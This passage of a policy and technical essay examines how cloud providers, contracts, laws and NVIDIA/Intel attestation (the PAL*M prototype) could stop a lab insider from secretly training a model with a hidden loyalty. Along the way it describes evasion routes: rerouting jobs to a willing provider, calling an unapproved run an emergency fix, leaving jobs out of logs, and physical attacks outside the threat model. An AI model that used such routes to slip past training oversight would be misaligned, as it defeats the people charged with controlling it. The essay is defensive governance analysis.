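Threats of smaller penalties are more believable. Microsoft, for example, disabled some subscriptions but kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel. Heim and colleagues also mention stopping a single workload, reducing a customer's compute, or imposing a fine, and they want a process for appeals. A provider could suspend a lab's research cluster but keep the machines that serve the public running. It can't reliably identify one bad model, though, since Heim and colleagues find that this would also require looking at the customer's code or data.

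Other providers would also have to cooperate. Heim and colleagues think evasion would be difficult for very large runs, because a developer might need more than ten providers to keep each share of a next-generation run below a threshold set just above current models. But for the altered model, one other provider that hasn't heard about the suspension would be enough. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about customers, possibly using cryptography that reveals only which customers two companies have in common. American competition law may limit such sharing, so they ask the government for guidance.

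Berger warns that security agencies may stop relying on private providers if companies cut them off often. Labs could react to frequent suspensions in the same way and build more of their own data centres, where no outside provider can refuse them.

That makes a narrow check before each job more attractive than a drastic penalty afterwards. But the check would depend on a contract, which the lab's chief executive signed and can ask to change. A long notice period, such as 90 days, would keep the chief executive from removing the check just before a launch. The provider has little reason to insist on such a clause with a customer this large, unless a regulator or one of the lab's own big customers demands it.

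## Who can give a cloud provider orders: Oracle and TikTok

Even if a lab persuades its cloud provider to check for two signatures before each training job, someone from the lab can later ask the provider to turn the check off. Unless somebody has arranged otherwise, the provider will comply, because cloud providers take orders from their customers and a lab's leadership decides who speaks for the lab.

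Standard cloud contracts leave little doubt that the provider takes orders from the customer. Under Amazon Web Services' customer agreement, the customer is responsible for what happens in its account and can end the agreement at any time by giving notice and closing the account. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also requires a provider to process a customer's personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires something else. Frontier labs negotiate their own contracts and keep most of them secret, but a lab has no obvious reason to seek terms that let its provider disobey it.

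The administrator accounts work the same way. Every Amazon cloud account has a root user, who can normally reach everything in it. A large company groups its accounts under a management account, which can restrict the others but is exempt from those restrictions. On Microsoft's cloud, a Global Administrator can take control of every subscription in the company's directory. Amazon has a storage setting that stops even the root user from deleting a file before a chosen date, but the company can still delete the file by closing the account.

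The chief executive may never have logged in to these systems, but can replace an administrator who refuses an order. An outsider can interfere only if the provider has promised someone else that it won't simply obey the lab.

### Oracle's powers over TikTok

The best-documented attempt to arrange such a promise involved the video app TikTok, whose Chinese owner, ByteDance, developed the recommendation engine that picks videos for about 170 million Americans. US officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data or influence what those people saw, and they began negotiating safeguards with TikTok in 2019. Axios' *Scoop* (2020) described an early term sheet under which Oracle, an American cloud company, would review TikTok's source code and every update to it. This plan grew into Project Texas, in which TikTok moved its US service to Oracle's cloud and created a separate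 subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), to protect the service.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024) for TikTok's case contains the most detailed account of Oracle's intended powers, a draft agreement with the government from August 2022. The government never accepted the draft, though TikTok said it had put parts of it into practice. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the app unless ByteDance gave up control of it. TikTok argued in court that the draft would have been a less drastic solution. The judges deferred to the officials who had rejected it after more than two years of talks, as the law blog Notice & Comment recounts.

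President Trump delayed enforcing the ban while investors arranged a deal. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) approved their plan, and in January 2026 the TikTok USDS Joint Venture announced that it had taken over the US service. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture. The table compares the draft with the terms disclosed in the order and the announcement.

| | Draft agreement, 2022 | Joint venture, 2026 |
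|---|---|---|
| Host | US service runs in Oracle's cloud, apart from some servers that deliver videos | Oracle's cloud holds US user data and the recommendation algorithm |
| Inspect | Oracle reviews all code: app updates before release, server updates up to 30 days afterwards | The venture reviews code, with Oracle assisting |
| Compile | Only USDS and Oracle | Not disclosed |
| Retrain | Training happens only in Oracle's cloud, and Oracle tests the engine against USDS's documentation | "Trusted security partners" do it, according to the order; the venture does it, according to the announcement |
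| Block | Oracle must sign the inventory of components before server software goes live, and can cut off some unexpected traffic to ByteDance | Not disclosed; the order mentions "intense monitoring" |
| Report to | Government monitoring agencies and an independent monitor | The Attorney General |

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the program that machines run. If ByteDance had done the compiling, it could have shown Oracle clean code and shipped a program built from different code.

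### Who could overrule Oracle

Under the draft, TikTok would have paid Oracle but could not have fired it on its own. TikTok could ask the monitoring agencies to remove Oracle only if it had evidence that Oracle had broken the contract, and the agencies had to consent in writing. The agencies could also replace Oracle themselves or order changes to the contract. TikTok and Oracle had to submit any changes of their own to the agencies, and a change counted as approved if the agencies did not respond within 45 days.

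The draft also addressed less obvious ways to weaken an inspector. Oracle alone would decide when an inspection was finished. If Oracle ran short of money or time, ByteDance would have to fix the shortage within 15 days, and the agencies would be told if five days passed without a solution. If Oracle found malicious code, it would tell the agencies before it told ByteDance. If Oracle and USDS disagreed about whether code was safe, USDS's security committee would decide, but Oracle could appeal to the agencies, whose decision would be final.

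Much less is public about the 2026 arrangement. It is unclear who can change Oracle's contract, or what part Oracle has in retraining the algorithm. In September 2025, according to Dawn, a White House official told reporters that the security provider would fully inspect and retrain the algorithm, and the executive order is similar. Four months later the venture announced that it would do the retraining itself. Oracle now also owns 15% of the venture and has an executive on the venture's board, whereas the 2022 draft would have barred Oracle from acquiring any stake.

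There is little evidence of how well any of this works. In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle that it had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings. He asked, among other things, whether Oracle's employees would review any source code at all. In a letter to the joint venture on the same day, Markey (2026) complained that it had published no timeline or status update for the code review or the retraining. He cited a Justice Department official's court statement that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a full review to take three years. The 2022 draft had allowed 180 days, or about 11 million lines a day.

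Markey also described how ByteDance might get around the inspection by hiding a manipulative change in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to choose between leaving its users exposed and releasing code that nobody had properly checked. The lab's chief executive could put a provider in the same position by calling an unapproved training job an emergency fix.

In August 2026 the White House lifted its ban on TikTok on government devices. It cited the app's new ownership, according to China Money Network's *TikTok Ban Lifted on US Government Devices Amid Ownership Shift* (2026), so the lifting doesn't show whether the inspections work. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) objects that ByteDance still controls the source code and that TikTok was already retraining its recommendation software on American data before the deal.

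### How much of this would carry over to a lab

Training is roughly like compiling a program, in that it turns inputs people can inspect into a product they can't easily read. A provider could therefore play the role that the 2022 draft gave Oracle. It would take the approved program and data, run the job itself, sign the resulting weights, and refuse to serve any weights it hadn't signed. The engineer could still run an unapproved model elsewhere, just as the draft left ByteDance free to train whatever it liked in China.

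Other parts of the TikTok arrangement fit an AI lab poorly. The government was worried about ByteDance and was prepared, under the draft, to let USDS do the training, but in a lab the people under suspicion control the training team. Oracle would have tested the recommendation engine against documentation that USDS wrote. If a lab's leadership writes that documentation, it can describe the altered goal as the intended one, so the two approvers would have to sign that description as well.

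Thirty days is also too long for a lab. It may be tolerable for a change to a video feed, but the altered model could do its damage in an afternoon. The draft also ruled out adverse findings based solely on what the app showed people, because machine learning can produce varied results without anyone breaking the rules. That is reasonable for video recommendations, but odd behaviour in a lab's model may be the first sign of a secret loyalty, so an overseer should at least be able to open an investigation because of it.

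### A German trustee and a lender's hold on a bank account

Microsoft tried a different division of authority in Germany. From 2016 it offered a version of its cloud in which T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. Microsoft supplied the technology, but its staff could access the data only with permission from T-Systems or the customer, and under T-Systems' supervision. This was meant to reassure customers who feared that an American court or agency would order Microsoft to hand over their files, because Microsoft could truthfully answer that it couldn't access them on its own.

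Microsoft's German cloud shows that a large cloud company can run a service while another company controls access to it. But T-Systems protected customers from Microsoft and left them free to give any order they liked, while a trustee for training controls would have to restrain the customer. The German service also depended on demand. It cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and was isolated from it. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. A lab's leadership could likewise drop an optional trustee because it was slow and expensive.

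Banking has a closer equivalent, the account control agreement, which a lender often wants when it accepts a company's bank account as security for a loan. The borrower, the lender and the bank all sign it. Under section 9-104 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American states' commercial law, the bank agrees to follow the lender's instructions about the money "without further consent by the debtor". In some agreements the borrower can't withdraw anything from the start. In others the borrower uses the account normally until the lender sends a notice, after which the bank obeys only the lender.

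The bank checks that the notice came from the right person, without investigating whether the borrower has missed a payment. It usually acts on the notice within a day or two, and the agreement typically protects it from being sued for doing so. This arrangement suits a cloud provider, which could check a signature without having to judge whether a model's new goal was improper.

The borrower can try to get around this by telling its customers to pay into an account at another bank. Lenders therefore make borrowers promise in the loan agreement not to open other accounts without permission, and borrowers agree because they want the loan. Nobody has comparable leverage over most AI labs, although a defence ministry that planned to buy a lab's models might.

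### Clauses for a lab's contract

A contract that could survive the chief executive's phone call would need at least these terms:

- The contract names an outside instructor, perhaps an audit firm or a panel that the lab's largest customers choose. The provider follows the instructor's orders about the approval check without asking the lab. The instructor can stop a job or update the list of approvers, but can't start a job or read the lab's data. The instructor signs the contract too, so that it can sue if the others ignore it.
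- The lab can't amend or end the arrangement without the instructor's written consent. Silence should count as a refusal, unlike in the TikTok draft, because otherwise a distracted instructor gives permission by default. The same rule has to cover the root user and anyone else who could switch the check off or close the account.
- The lab gives the instructor notice, say 90 days, before moving training to another provider or to its own machines. The provider reports any large export of weights that it notices. Neither promise stops the engineer from copying the weights, but an undeclared move would at least be a breach that the instructor could act on.
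- The provider isn't liable to the lab for obeying the instructor in good faith, even if the instructor turns out to be wrong. Without this, the provider's lawyers would probably tell it to side with the customer who can sue for a ruined launch.

The instructor also needs pay that the lab can't cut off. Under the TikTok draft, the companies would have put a separate code inspector's fees into escrow, a fund held by a third party, every year. Emergencies need a procedure as well. Pirate Wires reported that Project Texas allowed Oracle to relax its restrictions on data access in "emergency situations". For a lab, it would be safer to have an instructor on call who can approve an urgent safety fix within the hour, and to treat any job approved this way as provisional until both approvers have signed.

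The lab's leadership would still have to agree to all this. A chief executive might agree in a calm year, to win a contract or reassure investors, and regret it later. Borrowers similarly sign account control agreements when they need the money.

### Contracts, laws and orders

The provider can also break the contract. A court would often award the instructor money rather than force the provider to keep checking signatures, and the instructor may have trouble showing that it lost money. Or all three parties could agree to cancel the arrangement. Legal authority over the provider, by contrast, wouldn't depend on the lab's consent.

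The 2024 TikTok law applied directly to hosting companies, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. For 170 million users, that would be up to $850 billion, enough to make a host obey the law over any customer's wishes. TikTok went offline in the US just before the ban took effect in January 2025. It came back within a day, after President-elect Trump promised that companies that kept the app running would not face penalties.

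For the next year the ban remained law and providers kept hosting TikTok. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and the President ordered the Attorney General not to in a series of executive orders. The September 2025 order also required the Attorney General to write to providers saying that they had not violated the law. Investors in TikTok's competitors went to court, and *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) contends that the final deal preserves the "operational relationship" with ByteDance that Congress had prohibited. So a statute can prevent a customer's chief executive from controlling a provider, but its enforcement may depend on one official. That is a serious weakness if a lab's leadership and a government might work together.

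**Court order.** A federal injunction in the United States binds the parties to a case and anyone who knows about the injunction and actively helps them violate it. A provider that received a copy would take a real risk by running the forbidden job. But someone has to sue first, with evidence that the lab violated their legal rights. Breaking the lab's own two-approver rule probably violates no outsider's rights, unless the lab promised the rule to a customer or a regulator. Courts can act within hours in an emergency, but the engineer's job takes only eleven minutes.

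A regulator can issue an order faster than a court can, and without waiting for someone to sue, but only if a law gives it that power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. That order would go to the lab, whose leadership might stall. If the model runs on rented machines, an order to the cloud provider would avoid that problem.

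### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broader proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals seem to target AI developers rather than the companies that host them, so none would make a cloud provider check a lab's approvals. They are relevant here because they would create an outside regulator whom a lab's chief executive couldn't dismiss.

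The FRONTIER Act would probably change the least. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which included independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that varied by developer size. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor might still ask to see the approvals for each training step, and a lab that had promised to keep them would have to explain any gaps.

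Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab released an advanced model. The regulator could require a complete training record before granting approval, as a defence ministry might before buying a model. How well this worked would depend on whether approval also covered later changes to the weights. A model that the lab used only internally might never need approval.

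The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to overseeing training because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. An evaluator inside the company could hear about the missing approvals from the engineer, or from the colleague who refused before her. With the right legal powers, the evaluator could also be the outside party whose orders the cloud provider follows.

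But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would also answer to the government, so the executive branch might be able to stop them from acting, as it stopped the TikTok ban. A lab could reduce this risk by requiring a second, private party to agree before the provider stops checking signatures.

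## Labs that own their data centres and providers that own shares in labs

A cloud provider can enforce a training control only if the lab rents its machines. Of the five leading American labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their machines, and the companies they rent from include some of their largest shareholders.

### Where the leading labs train

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each lab was using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, along with the main owners of the machines and their 2026 stakes in the lab.

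| Lab | Compute in use | Main owners of the machines | Owner's stake in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Microsoft about 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google; also SpaceX and CoreWeave from 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta | Parent company |
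| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX | Parent company |

The compute figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its machines between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Ownership is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major stand-alone lab that owned most of its compute, until SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

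The largest sites follow the same pattern. Epoch AI puts SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts, Oracle's Abilene site for OpenAI has 824, and Meta's own Prometheus has 676.

A lab can also rent its data centres to another lab. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1 since May 2026. It also uses part of Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic runs finished models on Colossus 1 and doesn't train there. Anthropic calls Amazon its primary provider for training.

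Anthropic's arrangements may soon be harder to classify. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which outside partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic will still formally have an outside provider, but a company that looks after power and cooling may never see the queue of training jobs, so it could be a weaker overseer than Amazon is now.

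### Shares, rent and commissions

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, Amazon's shares in it were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12%.

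These shares carry no votes. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. So Amazon can't vote out a chief executive who breaks the lab's training rules. But Amazon still makes money when the lab's value rises, which alone makes it a less reliable enforcer.

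Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in early 2026, including securities convertible into shares, and had paid in $11.8 billion by the end of March, according to bubbles.town's summary of its accounts. Later fundraising may have reduced the percentage. Microsoft also has a stake in Anthropic, on which it reported a $3.2 billion gain (Microsoft, 2026).

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips and holds the keys behind their attestation reports, also invests in labs. It committed $10 billion to Anthropic in late 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and bought more shares at the flotation. OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia in February 2026. Nvidia would risk its business with every other customer if it vouched for a false report, so its shares in any one lab are probably a minor worry.

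Providers also earn money by renting capacity to labs. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google by 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. These commitments should make it easier for a provider to enforce controls, because the lab can't save the money by taking its work elsewhere. But Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers capacity, and a lab could argue that a blocked machine wasn't delivered. SpaceX has less protection. Its agreements with Anthropic are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

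Cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through their marketplaces. These sales supplied about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A provider that held up a new model over a missing signature would therefore delay its own income.

American regulators have studied these relationships for their effects on competition. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had obtained shares and rights to revenue, and in some cases rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that labs might struggle to switch providers, and that investors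 could see sensitive technical and business information that others couldn't. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

The FTC's findings suggest that investors have some of the leverage that lenders use to get account control agreements. If a cloud company can get consultation rights in return for its money, it could probably get a two-signature check as well. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has another $30 billion of funding for Anthropic that it can tie to revenue targets. Such targets reward the lab for launching sooner, but Google could make some of the money depend on training records instead.

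### Three problems with different solutions

A lab that owns its data centres has no outside provider to enforce training controls. At Google, Meta and SpaceX, one chief executive can give orders to both the lab and the people who run its machines. Google could still hold DeepMind to a rule, since DeepMind's head doesn't run Google's data centres, but nobody in either organisation could hold Google's own chief executive to it. Egan and Heim expected that the government would need extra legal authority to apply customer checks to compute that a company uses in-house. Enforcement therefore has to come from some other outsider or from controls in the hardware.

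**The provider gains from the lab's success.** Even if nobody proposes anything improper, this may lead the provider's managers to assign too few people to check approvals, or to accept the lab's explanation too quickly. Anthropic warns investors that its partners' overlapping roles create conflicts that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

A shareholder's interests don't always match the chief executive's. A model that secretly served the chief executive could be a disaster for the lab's other owners. A shareholder such as Amazon has a good reason to stop that kind of abuse, but much less reason to stop a rushed launch that might raise the share price. But Amazon might not be able to tell the two apart, because in both cases it would see a missing signature and be told that the launch was urgent.

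Some providers compete with the labs they supply. Google and SpaceX would benefit if Anthropic got into trouble, which might make them inspect more keenly, but also make them more likely to exaggerate a problem or delay a job unfairly. Their accusations would need to be backed by evidence they couldn't fabricate.

The leaders of a lab and its compute provider could make a secret agreement even if the provider owns no shares in the lab. The lab's chief executive might promise a larger contract next year if the provider stays silent about a computing job this week, so making Amazon sell its stake wouldn't remove the risk.

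### Tirole's model of collusion

The economist Jean Tirole analysed secret agreements of this kind in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. The agent's output depends on effort and on working conditions that the owner can't observe. When conditions are good, the agent wants the owner to think they are bad, so that the agent can make little effort and still appear to have worked hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the real conditions, and can hide it but can't forge it. The agent may therefore offer the supervisor a bribe to hide it.

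Tirole proposes making the bribe not worth paying. The owner can pay the supervisor at least as much for proof as the agent would pay to suppress it, or change the agent's contract so that the agent gains less from hiding the truth. Either way, the possibility of collusion leaves the owner worse off even if nobody pays a bribe.

For a training control, the lab's leadership is the agent and the provider is the supervisor. The "owner" is whoever relies on the rule, such as a regulator or a defence ministry, and may not own any machines. The important proof is a record showing that a job ran without both approvals.

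The problem is worse here than in the case Tirole described, because the lab (the agent) already pays the provider (the supervisor) in the ordinary course of business. The lab could bribe the provider by renewing their contract on slightly generous terms, which would be hard to spot in a contract worth $110 billion. The defence ministry may have no contract with the provider through which to offer a reward.

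A simplified version of the provider's decision leaves out conscience and fear of prison. The provider colludes when

G > p × F

where G is its gain from staying silent, p is the chance of exposure, and F is the penalty if exposed, including lost business.

Suppose a provider owns 15% of a lab worth $1 trillion. The lab's chief executive wants to skip the approvals and launch a model three months early, which would raise the lab's value by 0.4%, or $4 billion. The provider's share of that is $600 million, and it expects another $100 million in rent and commissions, so its gain, G, is $700 million. If the chance of exposure is 2%, the penalty has to reach $35 billion to deter the provider. A provider with no shares would gain only the $100 million, so a $5 billion penalty would be enough.

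The shares also create part of the penalty. If exposure cut the lab's value by 10%, the provider's stake would lose $15 billion, and a regulator would need to add $20 billion to reach the $35 billion total. The $20 billion is still four times the penalty needed for the unrelated provider.

The provider's stake gains $600 million if the provider stays silent and loses $15 billion if somebody finds out, so owning the shares makes collusion less attractive when the chance of exposure is above 4%. Making violations easier to discover may therefore be more useful than forcing cloud companies to sell their shares.

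### Choosing among several providers

Using several providers instead of one makes a lab safer only if each provider has to approve or record the training run. If the lab can choose where to send the job, its chief executive needs the cooperation of only the most willing provider.

Suppose each of three providers has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to ignore a missing signature. If all three must approve the job, the chance that they all agree is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If only one must approve it, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With ten providers, that chance rises to about 65%. A provider that refused might report the request, which would discourage a chief executive from asking all ten. But the chief executive may not have to ask anyone, because the lab already knows which contracts include the check.

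Labs can currently choose where to run their work. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns its work to different clouds and chips, to save money and depend less on any one supplier. The engineer's job, which uses sixteen chips for eleven minutes, could also run at a much smaller company. Epoch AI estimates that five large companies own about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, which leaves about a third elsewhere.

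Joint approval also has a technical gap. Amazon can start a job it hosts without asking Google, even if Google is supposed to approve it. Google's refusal matters only if the finished model needs something from Google, such as a signature that all providers require before they will serve the weights. Shared records have the same limitation. Once every provider has a copy of an entry, the lab must corrupt all of the providers to remove it, but a job that Amazon never announces won't appear in any copy.

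The 0.1% figure is also too optimistic for Anthropic, since Amazon and Google both own part of it and might give in to the same argument. Every extra approver can delay an urgent safety fix. If each of three approvers is available 99% of the time, the lab can reach all of them only about 97% of the time, and one may be a rival that is slow to answer.

### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy for a lab that owns its machines is a separate operator. Meta could keep the buildings and chips while an independent company ran the software that starts training jobs, much as T-Systems controlled access to Microsoft's German cloud. Anthropic Direct shows that labs will accept outsiders running their buildings, though giving them control of the job queue is a bigger concession. The operator would need the protections of the outside instructor described earlier, including pay that the lab couldn't cut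 off, because auditors who depend on the company they audit tend to go easy on it. Even with those protections, Meta could secretly install sixteen chips in another building.

**Rotating operators** would make it harder for a lab to reward secret favours. An operator that must leave after three years can't count on a generous renewal, and its successor may find the jobs it overlooked. The lab would have to replace the people who control access and leave the machines where they are, because the data centre itself is too expensive to replace. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the cost of that site at $35.8 billion in August 2026. New operators would also depend on the lab to explain its systems, at least for the first few months.

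**Rewards for whistleblowers** would directly raise the chance of exposure. Egan and Heim suggest paying employees who report violations, as American financial regulators do. If ten people at the lab and the provider know about an unapproved job and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is about 40%. In the hypothetical example, the provider's expected loss on its shares would then be $6 billion, far more than it could gain.

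This looks like the best value of the five remedies while people still do the work. If AI systems run the job and only two people know, the figure falls to about 10%, which is another reason to worry about Forethought's scenario of an obedient AI workforce. A reward programme also needs fines to fund the rewards, and a lab that breaks its own two-approver rule usually isn't fined.

With a **public log**, the provider would publish a hash of every job record as soon as the job started, but the provider could still leave a job out. Outsiders can only roughly check the log against the size of a data centre. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and it mostly tracks American sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts. An omitted job on sixteen H100s would be too small to detect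 this way, since the chips and their servers draw about 23 kilowatts.

**Government inspectors** could enter a lab's own site without the lab's consent if Congress gave them the power. They could look for unlisted machines and compare job records with approvals. An inspector who checked a random 1% of jobs would have only a 1% chance of picking the engineer's, so inspectors would also need tips from staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will voluntarily host its planned evaluators even if its rivals don't.

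Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. Egan and Heim warn that an inexperienced regulator may come to depend on the industry for its expertise. The government is also a customer, since the Pentagon rents capacity on SpaceX's Colossus machines, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Forethought lists heads of state and lab leaders among the people most likely to use AI to seize power. If inspectors had to report missing approvals to Congress and a court at the same time, it would be harder for a head of state or a lab leader to silence them.

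## Attested fine-tuning on NVIDIA hardware

Even a lab that owns its data centres buys most of its chips from another company. NVIDIA's recent GPUs, which do much of the world's AI training, have a confidential mode in which they sign their own attestation reports. Outsiders can use these reports as evidence because even the lab's chief executive can't order anyone to edit them.

Ordinary remote attestation doesn't cover the data a program reads after launch. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended attestation to the weights, data and settings of a fine-tuning run.

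### One run from request to check

The PAL\*M prototype, published in January 2026, ran on one server with an Intel processor and a single H100. It used Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate a whole virtual machine from the server that hosts it. The virtual machine contained an operating system, the training software and the code that takes the measurements. In one experiment the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, on a cleaned version of Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses. A run goes like this:

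1. The server's operator chooses a virtual machine image, and an Intel module that the processor protects hashes the image before launch. The operator can start a dishonest image, but its hash won't match the approved one.
2. Whoever wants the run sends the server a request that names the operation, the starting model, the data and the settings. The request also contains a challenge, a value that ties the result to this particular request. The server saves everything to an ordinary disk, where the operator can still tamper with it.
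3. The virtual machine reads the files into protected memory and hashes what it has read. If it hashed the files on the disk and read them later, the engineer could swap one in between.
4. The GPU does the training and supplies a signed report on its firmware and configuration. It has shared an encrypted channel with the virtual machine since launch, so the operator can't quietly substitute another GPU.
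5. The virtual machine hashes the new weights and passes all the hashes, the challenge and the name of the operation to Intel's module. The processor adds the hash of the virtual machine and authenticates the bundle with a key that no software can read. A separate Intel enclave checks the bundle and signs it. Intel calls the signed result a quote.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, compares the virtual machine, the Intel module and the GPU with reference values, and then looks at the hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier that has received the new model can hash it to see whether it matches.

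The verifier doesn't have to be present during the run, so the team recommends basing the challenge on a timestamp instead of the usual random number from the verifier. A defence ministry could then check the quote a year later.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how a verifier checks the GPU's report. The GPU creates a new signing key each time it starts and certifies it with a permanent key inside the chip. The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's list of expected measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them one by one with those in the report. The verifier therefore relies on NVIDIA to say which chips are genuine and which firmware is acceptable.

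In the running example, the quote would include the hash of the data that the two approvers signed. A series of quotes could also supply the outside witness that a chain of approved training steps needs.

### Hashing records that arrive in random order

A large dataset won't fit in protected memory, so the virtual machine has to fetch records from the untrusted disk during training. It fetches them in random order because shuffling usually improves the model. An ordinary hash of the records would change with every shuffle, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with.

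PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the results together. For a dataset of n records, the combined hash is

H = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

where h turns a record into a large number, ‖ attaches the record's position in the dataset, and q is a prime number 2,048 bits long. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so shuffling has no effect on H. If the engineer replaces record 7 with an example that favours the chief executive, one factor changes and so does the product.

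The position numbers prevent the operator from swapping records. Without them, the operator could deliver record 12 when the program requested record 7, and vice versa, and the product would stay the same. This would let an attacker influence the order in which the model sees its examples, which can affect how the model behaves.

The method assumes that the program reads every record exactly once. A run that uses only part of a dataset needs a Merkle tree instead, which can verify individual records. If the approvers signed an ordinary hash of the dataset, a separate attested job has to show that both hashes belong to the same data.

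Hashing a record this way takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds, whatever the program does with it. This adds little to fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which takes about 311 milliseconds per record, but it greatly slows the preparation of raw text for training, which takes only about 4 milliseconds per record. The table shows how much longer each job took with PAL\*M, calculated from the reported running times.

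| Job | Length without PAL\*M | Added time, data in memory | Added time, data on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca | 4.3–4.5 hours | 0.19% | 1.42% |
| Fine-tune Gemma-3-4B on Alpaca | 5.4–6.0 hours | 0.10% | 2.14% |
| Fine-tune Phi-4-Mini on Alpaca | 2.8 hours | 0.17% | 1.38% |
| Train GPT-2 from scratch on BookCorpus | 6.7 hours | 0.01% | 5.94% |
| Prepare 1% of BookCorpus | 4 minutes | 0.44% | 60.35% |

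Producing the signed reports took about a second per run. The baseline for each comparison was the same job on a machine already in confidential mode, so the percentages exclude the overhead of that mode.

The experiments were small. Alpaca uses less than 90 megabytes of memory, and the prepared BookCorpus, a collection of novels, uses about 2.7 gigabytes. Training GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on about 572,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens took roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about a tenth of the compute for the engineer's job.

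Chantasantitam and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the server's software, disk and network, much like an engineer with administrator rights. They used a program for analysing security protocols to confirm that this attacker can't forge a quote. Their threat model excludes leaks through timing or power draw, attacks that only stop the run, and physical attacks such as tapping the memory or swapping the GPU. The exclusion of physical attacks matters most when a lab keeps the machines on its own premises.

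### From proof to enforcement

PAL\*M doesn't stop the engineer from running her job on an ordinary server, but she won't get an attestation quote if she does. Stopping her still depends on an outsider who holds the key to the encrypted starting weights.

Commercial software for releasing such keys already exists. In the "confidential containers" that NVIDIA supports, a key broker service releases the key once attestation succeeds. This is usually done to run a finished model on somebody else's machines. EnclaveX, which Schambach and colleagues built on TDX and NVIDIA's H200, is also meant for training and fine-tuning, but they published speed tests only for finished models.

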